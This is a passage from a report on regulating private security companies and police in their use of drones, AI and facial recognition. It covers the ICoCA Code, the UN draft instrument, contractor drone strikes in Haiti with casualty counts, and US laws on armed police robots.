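The Code's definition of security services does not mention technology, but ICoCA reads it as covering drones and AI because a company remains responsible for a service whatever means it uses to provide it. The definition's list of services is also open-ended. This reading is strongest for armed drones, since the list includes operating weapons systems, but it also holds for cameras that protect a building, since the list includes guarding property.

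Surveillance and cybersecurity are harder cases. The Code's list of services mentions surveillance only as a form of support for armed or security forces, which does not describe a contractor that monitors protesters for a mining company. ICoCA says surveillance can also be a tool in another listed service, such as guarding the mine. Cybersecurity is not on the list. ICoCA's General Assembly considered adding it in 2021 and left the matter for further consultation. The 2025 report still treats technology companies that sell cybersecurity as security companies under the Code, which goes further than the Assembly did.

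Some of the Code's general duties are well suited to AI. Article 21 requires companies to respect people's right not to suffer arbitrary interference with their privacy. Article 25 requires reasonable steps to ensure that a company's goods and services are not used to violate human rights, which ICoCA thinks could cover personal data that a client later uses to discriminate. Under the same article, a member that filmed migrants at sea for a border agency would have to ask who else receives the footage and what they do with it.

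The more specific rules fit drones and AI less well. Companies must write a report when, for example, their staff fire a weapon, escalate force or injure someone. Guards can turn a traveller away at a checkpoint because of a false facial recognition match without doing any of these things, so the company might never record the incident. Without a record, neither ICoCA nor an auditor could find out how often the software is wrong.

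The Code would be harder to apply to drone swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another and software works out what each should do, so that one operator can direct many at once. *PMSCs meet AI-driven swarm drones* (Štandekar, 2026, Journal of Conflict and Security Law) calls the resulting problems of accountability "paradigm-shifting". One reason may be that the Code's firearms rules, which tell companies what to require of their staff, assume that a member of staff judges whether a particular person poses an imminent threat. A pilot flying one drone can make that judgment, but an operator cannot make it for 50 drones that choose their own targets, and such a swarm would be an autonomous weapon. The better reading of the Code seems to be that a company unable to apply the rule should not fly the swarm at all. But ICoCA has not formally adopted that interpretation, and a company under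 pressure from a client would probably prefer a looser one.

ICoCA and ICT4Peace published a toolkit in November 2024 to fill in some of the missing detail. It gives companies practical, non-binding advice on surveillance and data, such as collecting no more personal data than they need and deciding how long to keep it. Bernard (2025), writing for ICoCA, acknowledged that the Code "has not yet been interpreted with tech in mind". ICoCA's strategic plan for 2024 to 2030 includes the goal of adding standards on new technologies to the Code.

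ICoCA's *Technology, Accountability and Governance*, its summary of the March 2025 workshop, describes two ways to do this. ICoCA could revise the Code itself, or leave the text alone and update the indicators that show whether a company complies. New indicators would be quicker to agree and easier to change as products change. For instance, an indicator could require a member to log every facial recognition alert and what its staff did about it. But indicators cannot easily extend the Code to businesses that its definitions leave out, which may include some of the most important AI suppliers.

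### Technology firms that do not call themselves security companies

Under the Code, a security company is any company whose activities include providing security services, "irrespective of how such company describes itself". This wording was useful when consultancies also supplied armed guards. It also means that a software firm that sells surveillance or intelligence cannot avoid the definition by calling itself a technology company.

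A company that fits the definition still has to join. According to Bernard, as of March 2025 ICoCA did not reach out to technology companies and had not yet developed the capacity to work with them. Participants in the workshop questioned whether amending the Code to force such companies into its framework would be effective. Traditional security companies join partly because clients ask them to, and the reputational risks of technology still seem smaller to them than those of more familiar scandals.

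It can also be unclear whether a firm provides a security service at all. Omnilert's staff review alerts from school cameras before passing them on, which looks much like the work of a guard in a control room. If Omnilert only licensed the software and the school reviewed the alerts, Omnilert would look more like the maker of the cameras. ICoCA describes a mobile app, Secura, that lets users call for help from partner companies, some of them armed. The partners provide the guards, but the app determines how requests reach them, so if a guard injures the wrong person after a confused request, both businesses may have contributed.

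According to the workshop report, another gap is that the Code concerns the use of a service, so it leaves out most of a product's development, including data collection before the product goes on sale. For example, Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, offered its system to Ukraine's defence ministry early in the war with Russia. Data protection authorities in several countries had objected to the company's unlawful processing of millions of people's personal data, which had taken place much earlier. A security company could use such a product with great care and still depend on that data. Article 25 may help a little, because it also requires members to take reasonable steps to ensure that their goods and services do not derive from human rights violations. It would bind the security company that buys the system, but not the developer.

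### The UN draft instrument

For over 15 years, the United Nations has tried to write a more authoritative set of rules. The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries' *Concept note on a possible legally binding instrument* recounts that the Working Group proposed a convention in 2010 and that governments discussed it over three sessions but did not adopt it. The draft before the UN Human Rights Council in 2011 already covered some matters related to technology. It named the right to privacy among the rights that companies' staff might violate, and its list of services included developing information security measures.

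In 2017 the Council set up a new negotiating group and told it not to prejudge whether the result would be binding. A 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council shows that the group's early draft drew on the Montreux Document, the Code and the proposed convention. The group was working on a fourth draft by its sixth session in April 2025. A fifth draft followed in October 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, which governments discussed at the seventh session. Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework* (2025) notes that the Council had extended the group's mandate until October 2026, so the talks would need another renewal to continue after that.

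The revised fifth draft covers more technology than the Code does. Its list of services includes operating weapons systems, intelligence and investigation, and support to armed forces in cyberspace. The preamble expresses concern that emerging technologies may enhance services that involve the use of force. States would license companies and promote human rights assessments, training and transparent contracts. Article 11 deals with weapons, but the October 2025 version still left open the choice between "should" and "shall", and between "States Parties" and "States Participants". "Shall" and "States Parties" are treaty terms, so the article left it unclear whether the instrument would be a treaty.

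Article 11 would do little about autonomous weapons. It tells states to stop security companies from receiving or using weapons that international law prohibits, and no treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons. Several delegations wanted to delete the text's bracketed examples, which include cyber weapons. Another paragraph would bar transfers of conventional arms to security companies where there is an overriding risk of abuse. This could stop the sale of a military drone, but it might not cover a civilian drone that a contractor later arms, because nobody exported it as a weapon.

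Mosidze recommends adding two duties that would help with drones. The first is to prevent diversion, meaning the delivery of weapons to an unauthorised user or their unauthorised use. In the Central African Republic, for example, Wagner staff reportedly used weapons that suppliers had transferred to state forces on other terms. The second is to keep records of the weapons that companies acquire and transfer. Investigators could then trace a drone to a contractor by its serial number, even if the contractor denied flying it.

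Surveillance is the draft's larger gap. Privacy International (2026) observes that surveillance was not a significant part of security companies' business when the negotiations were set in motion in 2017, and that it now is. The revised fifth draft mentions personal privacy only as a reason to keep some contract details secret, which protects companies' paperwork more clearly than it protects the people they watch. Privacy International therefore proposes several changes:

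- adding "digital surveillance technologies" to the definition of military and security services;
- naming surveillance, AI and biometric systems in the preamble;
- requiring companies to assess risks to personal data before and during their work, and to train staff in handling it;
- adding a new Article 11bis, modelled on the article about weapons.

Article 11bis would require states to regulate how security companies acquire and use surveillance technology, including AI tools. States would also have to ban technology whose design or foreseeable use is incompatible with human rights law, along with the unlawful sale or processing of personal data. A supplier can nearly always describe a lawful use for facial recognition, so the effect of the technology ban would depend largely on whether regulators judged foreseeable use by the customer's record as well as by the product. A campaigning organisation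 proposed the amendments, although many delegations at the seventh session said that the instrument should be "future proof".

The mercenary Working Group submitted its report on technology, A/HRC/63/31, to the Human Rights Council in September 2026. Its members warned that companies and mercenaries are increasingly using AI, drones and new surveillance tools in ways that threaten human rights, according to ABC Color's *Expertos alertan sobre el creciente uso de tecnologías como la IA* (2026). Its 2021 report described how clients might hire such companies for malicious cyber operations. The Working Group can recommend rules but cannot impose them, so the effect of both reports depends on the governments negotiating the draft.

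### A binding treaty or voluntary codes

Supporters of a treaty point first to weak national laws. The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries studied the legislation of 60 states between 2013 and 2016 and concluded that gaps in it called for a binding instrument. Working Group member Anton Katz cited poor registration and licensing and a lack of effective remedies for victims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN expert group cites need for global instrument regulating private security companies*. Both problems are worse when companies work across borders.

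Remote control strengthens the case for a treaty. A guard must enter the country where he works, so that country can refuse him a visa, inspect his rifle or arrest him. A drone pilot may sit in a second country and work for a company registered in a third, using software that runs on servers in a fourth. The country where the drone strikes may have a good licensing law but nobody within reach to prosecute. A treaty could oblige the pilot's country to license the work and share evidence, which the Montreux Document can only encourage.

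One argument for voluntary codes is that they can be agreed and updated faster than treaties. States completed the Montreux Document within about a year of the Nisour Square killings, while the UN negotiations have continued through two different groups. Technology changes faster than treaties, and ICoCA could update a compliance indicator without parliamentary ratification. Companies also help run the Code and have some reason to follow it, since membership can win them contracts. Participants in ICoCA's workshop wanted the discussion to shift from sanctions towards incentives of this kind.

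But incentives work only when clients care whether companies follow the rules. The workshop report notes that technology often lets companies sell services where traditional methods could not meet demand. Such companies need a convincing reason to limit themselves, and a government that hires contractors so that it can deny responsibility for their actions will not give them one.

The main difficulty for a treaty is that the states whose companies matter most may not join. The United States and the United Kingdom voted against setting up the first negotiating group in 2010, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined the 1989 mercenary convention. Without Russia, a treaty would not have applied to Wagner inside Russia. It could still help countries that want to regulate foreign contractors but lack the laws to do so, especially if the countries where pilots work also joined. That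 seems reason enough to want one, and work on the technical detail could continue through voluntary codes in the meantime.

Binding law can also fail to hold contractors accountable. In 2014, an American jury convicted four Blackwater guards over the Nisour Square killings, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020. The UN Working Group on mercenaries said the pardons violated US obligations under international law.

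## What happened when contractors flew armed drones in Haiti?

Vectus Global, an American security company run by Blackwater founder Erik Prince, is behind a campaign of armed drone strikes on Haiti's gangs. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé announced the first operation of a new task force on 1 March 2025. Soon afterwards, according to Amnesty International, the press reported a drone attack on the base of Jimmy Chérizier, the leader of Viv Ansanm, and within weeks it reported that the government had hired Vectus. The campaign has continued, and *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) puts the number of strikes at more than 2,000 by October 2026.

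### A task force outside the police

The task force consists of police officers, soldiers and foreign contractors, according to the UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026). The panel investigates breaches of UN sanctions on the country. The Haitian National Police does not oversee the task force, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic.

Reports differ on who commands the task force. Jurist says the prime minister controls it, while the Star-Telegram reports that it operates under Vectus's supervision. If the Star-Telegram is right, a private company supervises officers who have police powers, which reverses the usual arrangement when a government outsources security.

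Accounts of the contract also differ. In August 2025 a person with knowledge of the plans told Coto (2025), a reporter for the Associated Press, that Vectus would send nearly 200 people from various countries under a one-year deal. Prince told Reuters that month that he had a ten-year deal, under which the company would later help collect taxes, particularly at the Dominican border, according to Kolumn Magazine. Without the text of the contract, outsiders cannot tell which account is right or what rules the contract sets on the use of force. The US State Department said in 2025 that it was not paying Prince or his company for any work in Haiti (WLRN, 2025).

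### How the drones work

The contractors fly first-person-view quadcopters with explosives strapped to them. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) explains that the pilot wears a closed headset and sees the view from the drone until it explodes. The drones can fly between buildings and moving vehicles while their controllers track a suspect on live video, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians*.

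People piloted the drones remotely, so the campaign provides evidence about private force but little about autonomous weapons. It does show that having a human pilot with a live view of the target does not guarantee restraint.

The drones have also harmed people who were nowhere near a target. In March 2026 one fell into the courtyard of a house in the Martissant district and seriously injured two girls aged seven and nine. In August 2025 another exploded by accident at a police base and killed two officers.

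### Counting the dead

Human Rights Watch published the fullest count in *Haiti: Drone Strikes Put Residents at Risk* (March 2026). It found that 141 drone operations killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and 43 adults who reportedly belonged to no criminal group. There were nearly twice as many operations from November to January as in the previous three months.

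Human Rights Watch took its strike data from organisations working in Haiti. It also interviewed doctors, victims' relatives and community leaders, and used videos it had geolocated, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026). The count stops in January and relies on local organisations to say who belonged to a gang.

On average, each drone probably killed far fewer people than the almost nine that Il Post calculates. Il Post divides the deaths by the number of operations, but an operation can involve several drones. Its figure is far more than the one person that such drones usually kill in Ukraine.

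The UN human rights office reached almost the same civilian toll for nearly the same period. The two counts probably share some sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The table compares both counts with quarterly figures from the UN's Integrated Office in Haiti (BINUH). The quarterly figures come from BINUH's *Rapport trimestriel sur la situation des droits de l'homme en Haïti* (2026) and *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), a later BINUH release, and long extracts in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61*.

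| Source | Period | Type of strike | People outside gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | March 2025 to 21 January 2026 | Drones | 60 killed, at least 49 injured |
| UN human rights office, in Small Wars Journal | March 2025 to 15 January 2026 | Drones and helicopters | 60 killed, 49 injured |
| BINUH | July to September 2025 | Drones | 39 killed or injured |
| BINUH | October to December 2025 | Drones and a helicopter | At least 32 killed or injured |
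| BINUH, in Small Wars Journal | January to March 2026 | Drones | 69 killed or injured |
| BINUH | April to June 2026 | Drones | 9 killed or injured |

There were therefore about as many civilian casualties in the first three months of 2026 as in the previous six, and then the number fell steeply. Il Post reports that the strikes have slowed recently because the gangs have left some of the central districts that the drones hit most often.

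Gang members and relatives of the dead told Il Post that the contractors have killed hundreds of civilians. Recorded civilian casualties, including both deaths and injuries, total fewer than 200 up to June 2026. Gang members have reason to exaggerate, and a grieving family may deny that a son belonged to a gang. But the official counts could also be too low, because monitors cannot easily work in streets that gangs control and may have listed some residents as gang members by mistake. Il Post calls the data incomplete.

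Casualty counts differ even for a single attack. On 20 September 2025, two drones exploded in Simon Pelé, a neighbourhood of the capital, during a birthday celebration for the gang leader Steevenson Albert, known as Djouma. RNDDH's *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an investigation by a Haitian human rights network, says that many of the casualties were people at the party, including children. The UN human rights office counted four children killed while playing in a nearby street. Médecins Sans Frontières reported 13 dead, including three children, and the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, counted 15 civilians, eight of them children. Human Rights Watch found that more than half of the 17 child deaths it recorded occurred in this attack, at a sports centre where the gang was handing out gifts.

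The focus on civilians also understates the legal problem, because the law-enforcement standard protects gang members as well. Many of the other deaths may therefore be unlawful too. Human Rights Watch considered at least some of the strikes deliberate extrajudicial killings. Turk, the UN human rights chief, concluded in his 2026 report that the strikes could amount to "targeted killings", which human rights law forbids. Prince, who does not claim to be making arrests, told Paton Walsh and Hu that wars are won by removing large numbers of enemy fighters and that the best place for the gang members "is in the ground".

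Lawyers who regard the fighting as an armed conflict would accept some of these strikes as lawful, but they would have to ask whether the pilots in the Simon Pelé strike should have expected children at a party.

### Did the drones help the police?

Haitians have some reason to welcome the campaign, because gangs have killed thousands of people and driven more than a million from their homes. Prince says that before it began, police lost a truck to ambushes every week, often with everyone in it, and that this has stopped. Police retook an important telecommunications tower above Port-au-Prince in September 2025. Il Post asked a cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years whether the drones also do some good, and he nodded with resignation. He credits them with helping police take a checkpoint near Kenscoff, in the hills south of the capital, where they can control movement towards the city.

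UN monitors support part of this argument. BINUH found that gangs could not expand in the capital in the second half of 2025 and lost ground in several districts, including the city centre. The UN said in September 2026 that security operations had helped halt the gangs' advance in Port-au-Prince and cleared some areas. The Global Initiative found that the drones forced gang leaders to keep moving and made daylight attacks harder.

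However, the Panel of Experts credits new police equipment, better coordination, self-defence groups and fighting within Viv Ansanm as well as the drones. It reported in March 2026 that security forces had not fully retaken any gang territory and that all the top leaders were still free. Informers within the police and government often warned them before a raid. Leaders also dug shelters and surrounded themselves with residents. Some gangs turned the strikes to their advantage by paying for neighbours' funerals and medical care.

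Pressure on gangs in the capital may also have moved the violence elsewhere. *Is U.S. Haiti Policy an Opportunity for Success?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the operations are scattering gangs into suburbs and rural areas with few police. In July and August 2026, gangs killed 164 civilians around Kenscoff. Paton Walsh and Hu thought one massacre there was an attempt to gain leverage over the task force. Prince had said he aimed to open the road from Cap-Haïtien to the capital within a year, but gang checkpoints still blocked it after 18 months.

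Le Nouvelliste's *Sécurité : 1 167 morts et 459 blessés recensés au troisième trimestre 2026* (2026) reports 1,167 deaths nationwide from July to September, 7% fewer than the 1,251 in the same months of 2025. The fall could have many causes, so it doesn't show what effect the drones had. It seems the drones helped to stop the gangs' advance in the capital, but the police have too few officers to hold the ground they take.

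### Who checked the strikes

Haiti's justice system appears to have done nothing about the drone deaths. Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) reported in August that the UN had no information about any investigation into casualties from security operations, including those involving the private company. Evidence should exist, since the pilots work from live video and Paton Walsh and Hu saw a recording of one strike. Prosecutors did open a case about drones that gang members allegedly acquired in the Dominican Republic. It implicated 36 people, and prosecutors had released 23 of them by early 2026.

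Killings by ordinary police can at least be referred to the police inspectorate, which in 2025 received 222 alleged cases of actual or attempted extrajudicial execution from monitors and others. Referral does not guarantee punishment, and BINUH was still urging Haiti to bring accused officers to justice. But the task force works outside police oversight, so a family whose child died in a drone strike may not be able to get even a referral.

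The United States had more direct power over the company. An American company needs a State Department licence to provide defence services abroad, and the department can attach conditions to the licence or revoke it. The senior US diplomat in Haiti told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the department had licensed Vectus. Such licences are usually confidential, so the public cannot check whether this one limits strikes in crowded areas or requires reports of civilian deaths. The Leahy laws bar American aid to foreign security units that commit gross human rights violations, but a licence for services that someone else pays for is not aid.

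So far the licence has done more to permit Vectus's operations than to restrain them. In July 2026, four months after the Human Rights Watch report, Representative Joaquin Castro questioned officials about a Pentagon plan to "formalize" coordination between the task force, Vectus and the UN-backed Gang Suppression Force, according to Common Dreams.

The industry's code of conduct, which binds only companies that join, had no visible effect. Haiti, as the client, or the United States, as the licensing government, could have required the contractors to follow it.

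UN bodies did more than anyone else to establish what happened, but they had the least power to change it. BINUH published its counts every quarter, and Turk called the strikes probably unlawful in October 2025, before the pace of operations doubled. The Security Council can freeze assets and ban travel, but its Haiti sanctions target those who threaten the country's peace. In March 2026 the sanctions list named nine people and two gangs.

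Human Rights Watch asked the Gang Suppression Force to withhold operational support from Haitian forces until they had safeguards against unlawful killings. The force's spokesperson declined to comment on the report. The force says it uses drones only for reconnaissance, but the Panel of Experts described closer cooperation between the task force and the police units it backs.

### What the chain of command changes

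American contractors also guarded aid sites in Gaza in 2025 for the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which the United States and Israel supported. That July, the Associated Press reported, citing anonymous contractors, that some cameras at the sites used facial recognition. If the software matched a face to someone in its records, a name and age appeared on the screen. American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched the footage in the same control room. Safe Reach Solutions, one of the companies involved, denied gathering intelligence.

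This was AI assistance, and it is not clear what the analysts and soldiers did with a match. Since Gaza was at war, a correct match could have helped soldiers justify an attack. A victim would have to show that the contractors passed the information to the army, and the contractors and the army could each say that the other was responsible for its use.

Under an experimental scheme that began in late 2025, Ukraine lets companies form their own air-defence groups to protect factories, power plants and other important sites. The defence ministry authorises the groups, and they work within the air force's command system. Software may help a crew track a target, but the targets are drones and missiles, so a mistake is less likely to kill the wrong person than a mistake in a strike on a crowded street.

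Ukraine's arrangement also settles legal questions that remain open in Haiti. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state's armed forces include organised units under a command responsible to that state. A company crew that meets this test is part of Ukraine's forces, so Ukraine is responsible for its conduct. The air force can refuse permission to fire, and investigators know which officer to ask.

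The Haitian prime minister's role in creating the task force makes it easier to argue that the strikes are acts of the state. A prosecutor would still need to know who approved a particular target, and a pilot could blame either a Haitian official or a Vectus supervisor.

A chain of command gives investigators someone to question and someone with a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but it does not make force lawful. Haitian police officers had commanders, yet BINUH recorded 58 alleged extrajudicial executions by them in the last three months of 2025. The Pentagon's plan could provide a chain of command for the drone strikes if it names an officer who must approve each strike and report the deaths. If the plan only covers sharing intelligence and schedules, Vectus would gain official partners, but responsibility for the strikes would remain as unclear as before.

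## What limits police use of armed robots, drones and facial recognition?

Unlike the drone pilots in Haiti, police officers who use armed machines have a known employer, written rules on force and courts that will hear complaints. But judges and legislators wrote most of those rules for officers standing within reach of the suspect. Facial recognition raises a separate problem of evidence, because police use a company's software to help decide whom to arrest.

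### From the Dallas bomb robot to drones that restrain people

American police first killed someone with a robot in Dallas in July 2016 (Har and Lauer 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). Micah Johnson had shot and killed five officers and was holding out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot to a wall near him and detonated the explosive. An officer steered the robot, so AI played no part. A grand jury later declined to charge anyone.

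San Francisco had to decide in 2022 whether its police could use robots to kill. A new state law, AB 481, required elected officials to approve the department's policy on robots. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence forbidding the use of robots as force against any person, and the police struck it out. On 29 November the board voted 8–3 for a policy that let senior officers authorise killing by robot as a last resort. After a week of protests the supervisors reversed themselves and, according to The Robot Report, voted unanimously for a temporary ban.

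That June, Axon, which makes the Taser, had announced a Taser-armed drone days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. According to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), nine of the 13 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project. The board had reviewed armed drones before Uvalde, and the magazine reports that most members had advised Axon not to proceed.

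The vote did not stop Axon, but the public resignations led it to pause within days. The company could still end the pause whenever it liked. In 2019 it had accepted the board's advice to keep facial recognition off its body cameras, but in December 2025 it began testing body cameras with facial recognition with police in Edmonton, Canada.

Axon now sells SWAT teams small drones for scouting buildings before officers enter, according to DroneLife. Wrap Technologies went further in October 2025 with a payload that clips on to other companies' drones and fires eight-foot Kevlar cords that wrap around a person's arms or legs. A human pilot decides when to fire. DroneXL (2025) notes that Wrap had published no detailed use-of-force guidelines, and asks what happens if a cord catches someone's neck.

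Such a payload could spread quickly because many departments already have drones. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies held the federal waivers they need to send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers, according to Techdirt's *drone as first responder*. To arm these camera drones, a department would need only a new attachment and permission to use it.

### The police case for remote force

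Supporters argue that an officer who faces no danger has less reason to shoot. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, said in 2022 that a remotely operated, non-lethal drone was far safer than sending an armed human into a volatile setting. Police sometimes use robots with less-lethal weapons to drive armed suspects out of barricaded buildings, according to Police Magazine (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom of California wanted to keep that option when he vetoed a ban on armed robots in September 2024. Senator Jim Justice's office says drones could also protect captives, bystanders and the suspect.

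This argument is good when a gunman is firing at people, but weaker for everyday policing, where danger to officers is one reason they hesitate before using force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned San Francisco in 2022 that police equipment bought for extreme cases tends to end up in ordinary use. Less-lethal weapons can also kill. An estimate of 500 deaths from police use of Tasers between 2010 and 2021 came up in a congressional committee, according to Legis1's *House Passes HR 2189 Policing Bill to Exempt TASERs*.

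The intended purpose of police drones can widen before anyone buys one, as a bill in Congress shows. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study less-lethal police drones for active shooters only. It defines an active shooter as someone trying to kill people who will remain a threat unless police use force immediately. Senator Justice's office describes the bill's 2026 Senate companion as covering scenarios with significant risk to human life, such as hostage-taking. Hostage-taking may not fit the House definition, because hostage-takers often negotiate for hours.

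Evidence that the machines work is limited. Wrap's hand-held version succeeded in 86% of 224 documented uses, but critics told DroneXL that these were only about a tenth of the real total. The drone version has been through a controlled trial at the Texas headquarters of Mithril Defense, the school-drone company, but HSToday's *Wrap and Mithril Defense Showcase Drone-to-Human Interdiction Testing* relies on Wrap's own account of the trial. EFF objects that the school-drone demonstrations it has seen use stationary mannequins. A real gunman might shoot at the drone and hit pupils running away behind it.

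### How use-of-force law treats an officer who is not there

American courts judge police force under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable seizures. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court told courts to ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, and to allow for split-second judgments in tense situations. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), an officer may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only with good reason to think the suspect threatens death or serious injury to someone.

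A remote operator is not on the scene in the sense the Court meant. Remote operators cannot claim to have feared for their own lives, so they must point to danger to someone else, such as a hostage or officers who would otherwise have to go in. The allowance for split-second judgment is also much weaker if the operator had twenty minutes, a live video feed and a supervisor sitting alongside. In Dallas, police relied on the danger to officers who would have had to approach Johnson. The hard question was whether police could have kept him contained and waited.

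American law does not clearly require police to wait before using force. Force must be reasonable, but courts do not require the least harmful option available. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a rule under which some courts had considered only the moment of threat. Courts can now also consider the events leading up to it, which might include the decision to send an armed robot instead of a phone for talking to a negotiator. Human rights law sets a stricter standard for law enforcement, allowing intentional killing only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

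A victim who proves that police used excessive force may still not win damages. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, officers do not pay damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. Courts usually look for earlier cases with similar facts, and hardly any involve robots. The first people hurt by a tether fired from a drone may therefore get no damages, even if their cases establish the rule for later victims.

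### Bans and approval votes

Since the general law leaves so much open, legislators have tried to write specific rules. A 2018 federal law forbids anyone to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission. By 2017 seven states, including Maine and Virginia, had barred police from using armed drones, and Florida followed that year, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev, a mirror of articles from The Verge. Guariglia (2026), writing for EFF in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, therefore goes a little too far in saying that many lawmakers and residents are realising that no laws protect them from armed police machines.

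These rules have large gaps. The federal law covers only aircraft, so it would not have applied to the Dallas robot. In North Dakota, a 2015 bill would have banned all weapons on police drones, but a lobby group amended it to ban only lethal ones (*Police in North Dakota can now use drones armed with tasers*, thevergetoday.pages.dev).

In an article published before Guariglia's, EFF listed requirements for a sound ban, each addressing a gap of this kind. EFF says a ban should cover both drones and ground robots, and should extend to less-lethal force, which San Francisco's policy did not cover. EFF also wants cities and states to stop buying armed machines, so that a later council cannot relax the rules for equipment the police already own.

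Massachusetts has come closest to outlawing armed robots. The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to make, sell, possess or operate a robot carrying a weapon, punishable by at least 18 months in custody. Chemical irritants would count as weapons. Using any robot to restrain a person would also be a crime, for police as well as civilians, which would rule out Wrap's tether. The federal military, the state's National Guard and some defence contractors would be exempt. The bill passed the House by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026, and the law firm Mintz (2026) described it as still under review in June.

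The bill would allow police to use armed robots only on explosives or "for the destruction of property" when there is an imminent threat to life, whereas Athol Daily News (2026) reported that police could still use them against imminent threats. Police might still argue that blowing up the wall beside a gunman, as in Dallas, destroys property, so the regulations that the state must write would be important. The warrant clause and the duty to report each use every quarter cover only robots that carry a weapon or a disrupter (a device for disabling bombs). Neither would apply to ordinary camera drones, although the newspaper reported that police would need a warrant to use drones for surveillance.

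A new Ohio law requires police to get a warrant for a drone search wherever they would need one to search in person, with several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026).

Bills on armed robots differ in whether they cover police. A New York proposal would have applied to civilians, while one in Montana would have bound police too, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. New York City council members proposed a ban on armed police robots in 2021, and Human Rights Watch urged other cities to copy it in *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021). California's vetoed bill deliberately gave police no exemption, and its author, Akilah Weber, told reporters that late opposition had "blindsided" her, according to DroneXL (2024). In Atlanta, council member Liliana Bakhtiari has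 introduced a Human Authority over Lethal Technology Act, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). If such a law requires only that a human make the decision, it would still allow police to kill someone with a remotely controlled robot, as they did in Dallas.

California's AB 481, in force since 2022, takes another approach and bans nothing. It works as follows:

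1. A police department that wants military equipment, which includes remote-controlled ground and aerial vehicles, publishes a draft policy at least 30 days before a public hearing. The policy has to cover purposes, costs, training, legal limits and complaints.
2. The city council or county board votes. It may approve only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy protects the public's rights.
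3. The department reports every year on how it used the equipment, and the elected body decides whether to renew its approval.

Borrowed and donated equipment also requires a vote, so a company cannot avoid one by offering a free trial. The weakness of this procedure is that the result depends on who turns up. Under it, San Francisco's supervisors approved letting police use robots to kill, then reversed the decision a week later because the public had noticed.

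San Francisco voters then loosened the city's own controls in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before its policy goes to the Board of Supervisors. Lipton and Hussain (2026) argue in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that police drone use has since outpaced the written policy and escaped local and state oversight. Their Spanish version, *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*, gives the figures as about 350 drone deployments in 2024 and more than 3,500 in the first five months of 2026.

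| Rule | Exploding ground robot used against a person | Drone that fires a tether | Unarmed camera drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law of 2018 | Outside its scope | Needs FAA permission if the tether is a "dangerous weapon" | Outside its scope |
| San Francisco's 2022 reversal | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| California's AB 481 | Needs a public vote | Needs a public vote | Needs a public vote |
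| Massachusetts bill | Banned, subject to the property exception | Banned | Legal, unless used to threaten, harass or restrain |

### Did the robot makers keep their pledge?

In October 2022 six companies, led by Boston Dynamics, promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible".

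Boston Dynamics seems to have kept its word. Its licence terms forbid customers to arm its robots, and the company says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does, according to the ACLU of Florida. It helped draft the Massachusetts legislation, which robotics experts testified for in July 2025 (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). A ban also suits the company commercially, because a competitor's armed robot could make the public afraid of every robot dog.

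Unitree's record on the pledge is harder to judge. In 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from one of its robot dogs, and in May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers with a rifle-carrying robot that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree said that it did not sell to the Chinese military. That may be true even if the robot was a Unitree model, because armies can get commercially available robots through resellers. The pledge has no way to trace robots after they are sold and no penalty for breaking it.

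Some of the most important companies never signed. Ghost Robotics had already shown a robot with a rifle, which it marketed to the military. Skydio, a leading supplier of American police drones, once gave the impression that it would stop the military from arming its drones, but its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in 2026 that such rules were "ultimately misguided". He was answering a question about soldiers, but EFF's worry is reasonable because a supplier's reluctance is still one of the main obstacles to armed police drones in most of the United States.

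### Facial recognition: when a lead becomes an arrest

Facial recognition software assists police by comparing a face from, say, a shop's camera with a database of photographs and returning a list of similar faces, ranked by score. An analyst or detective then picks one. Most American departments that use the software have a rule that a match is only a lead, so officers need other evidence before an arrest.

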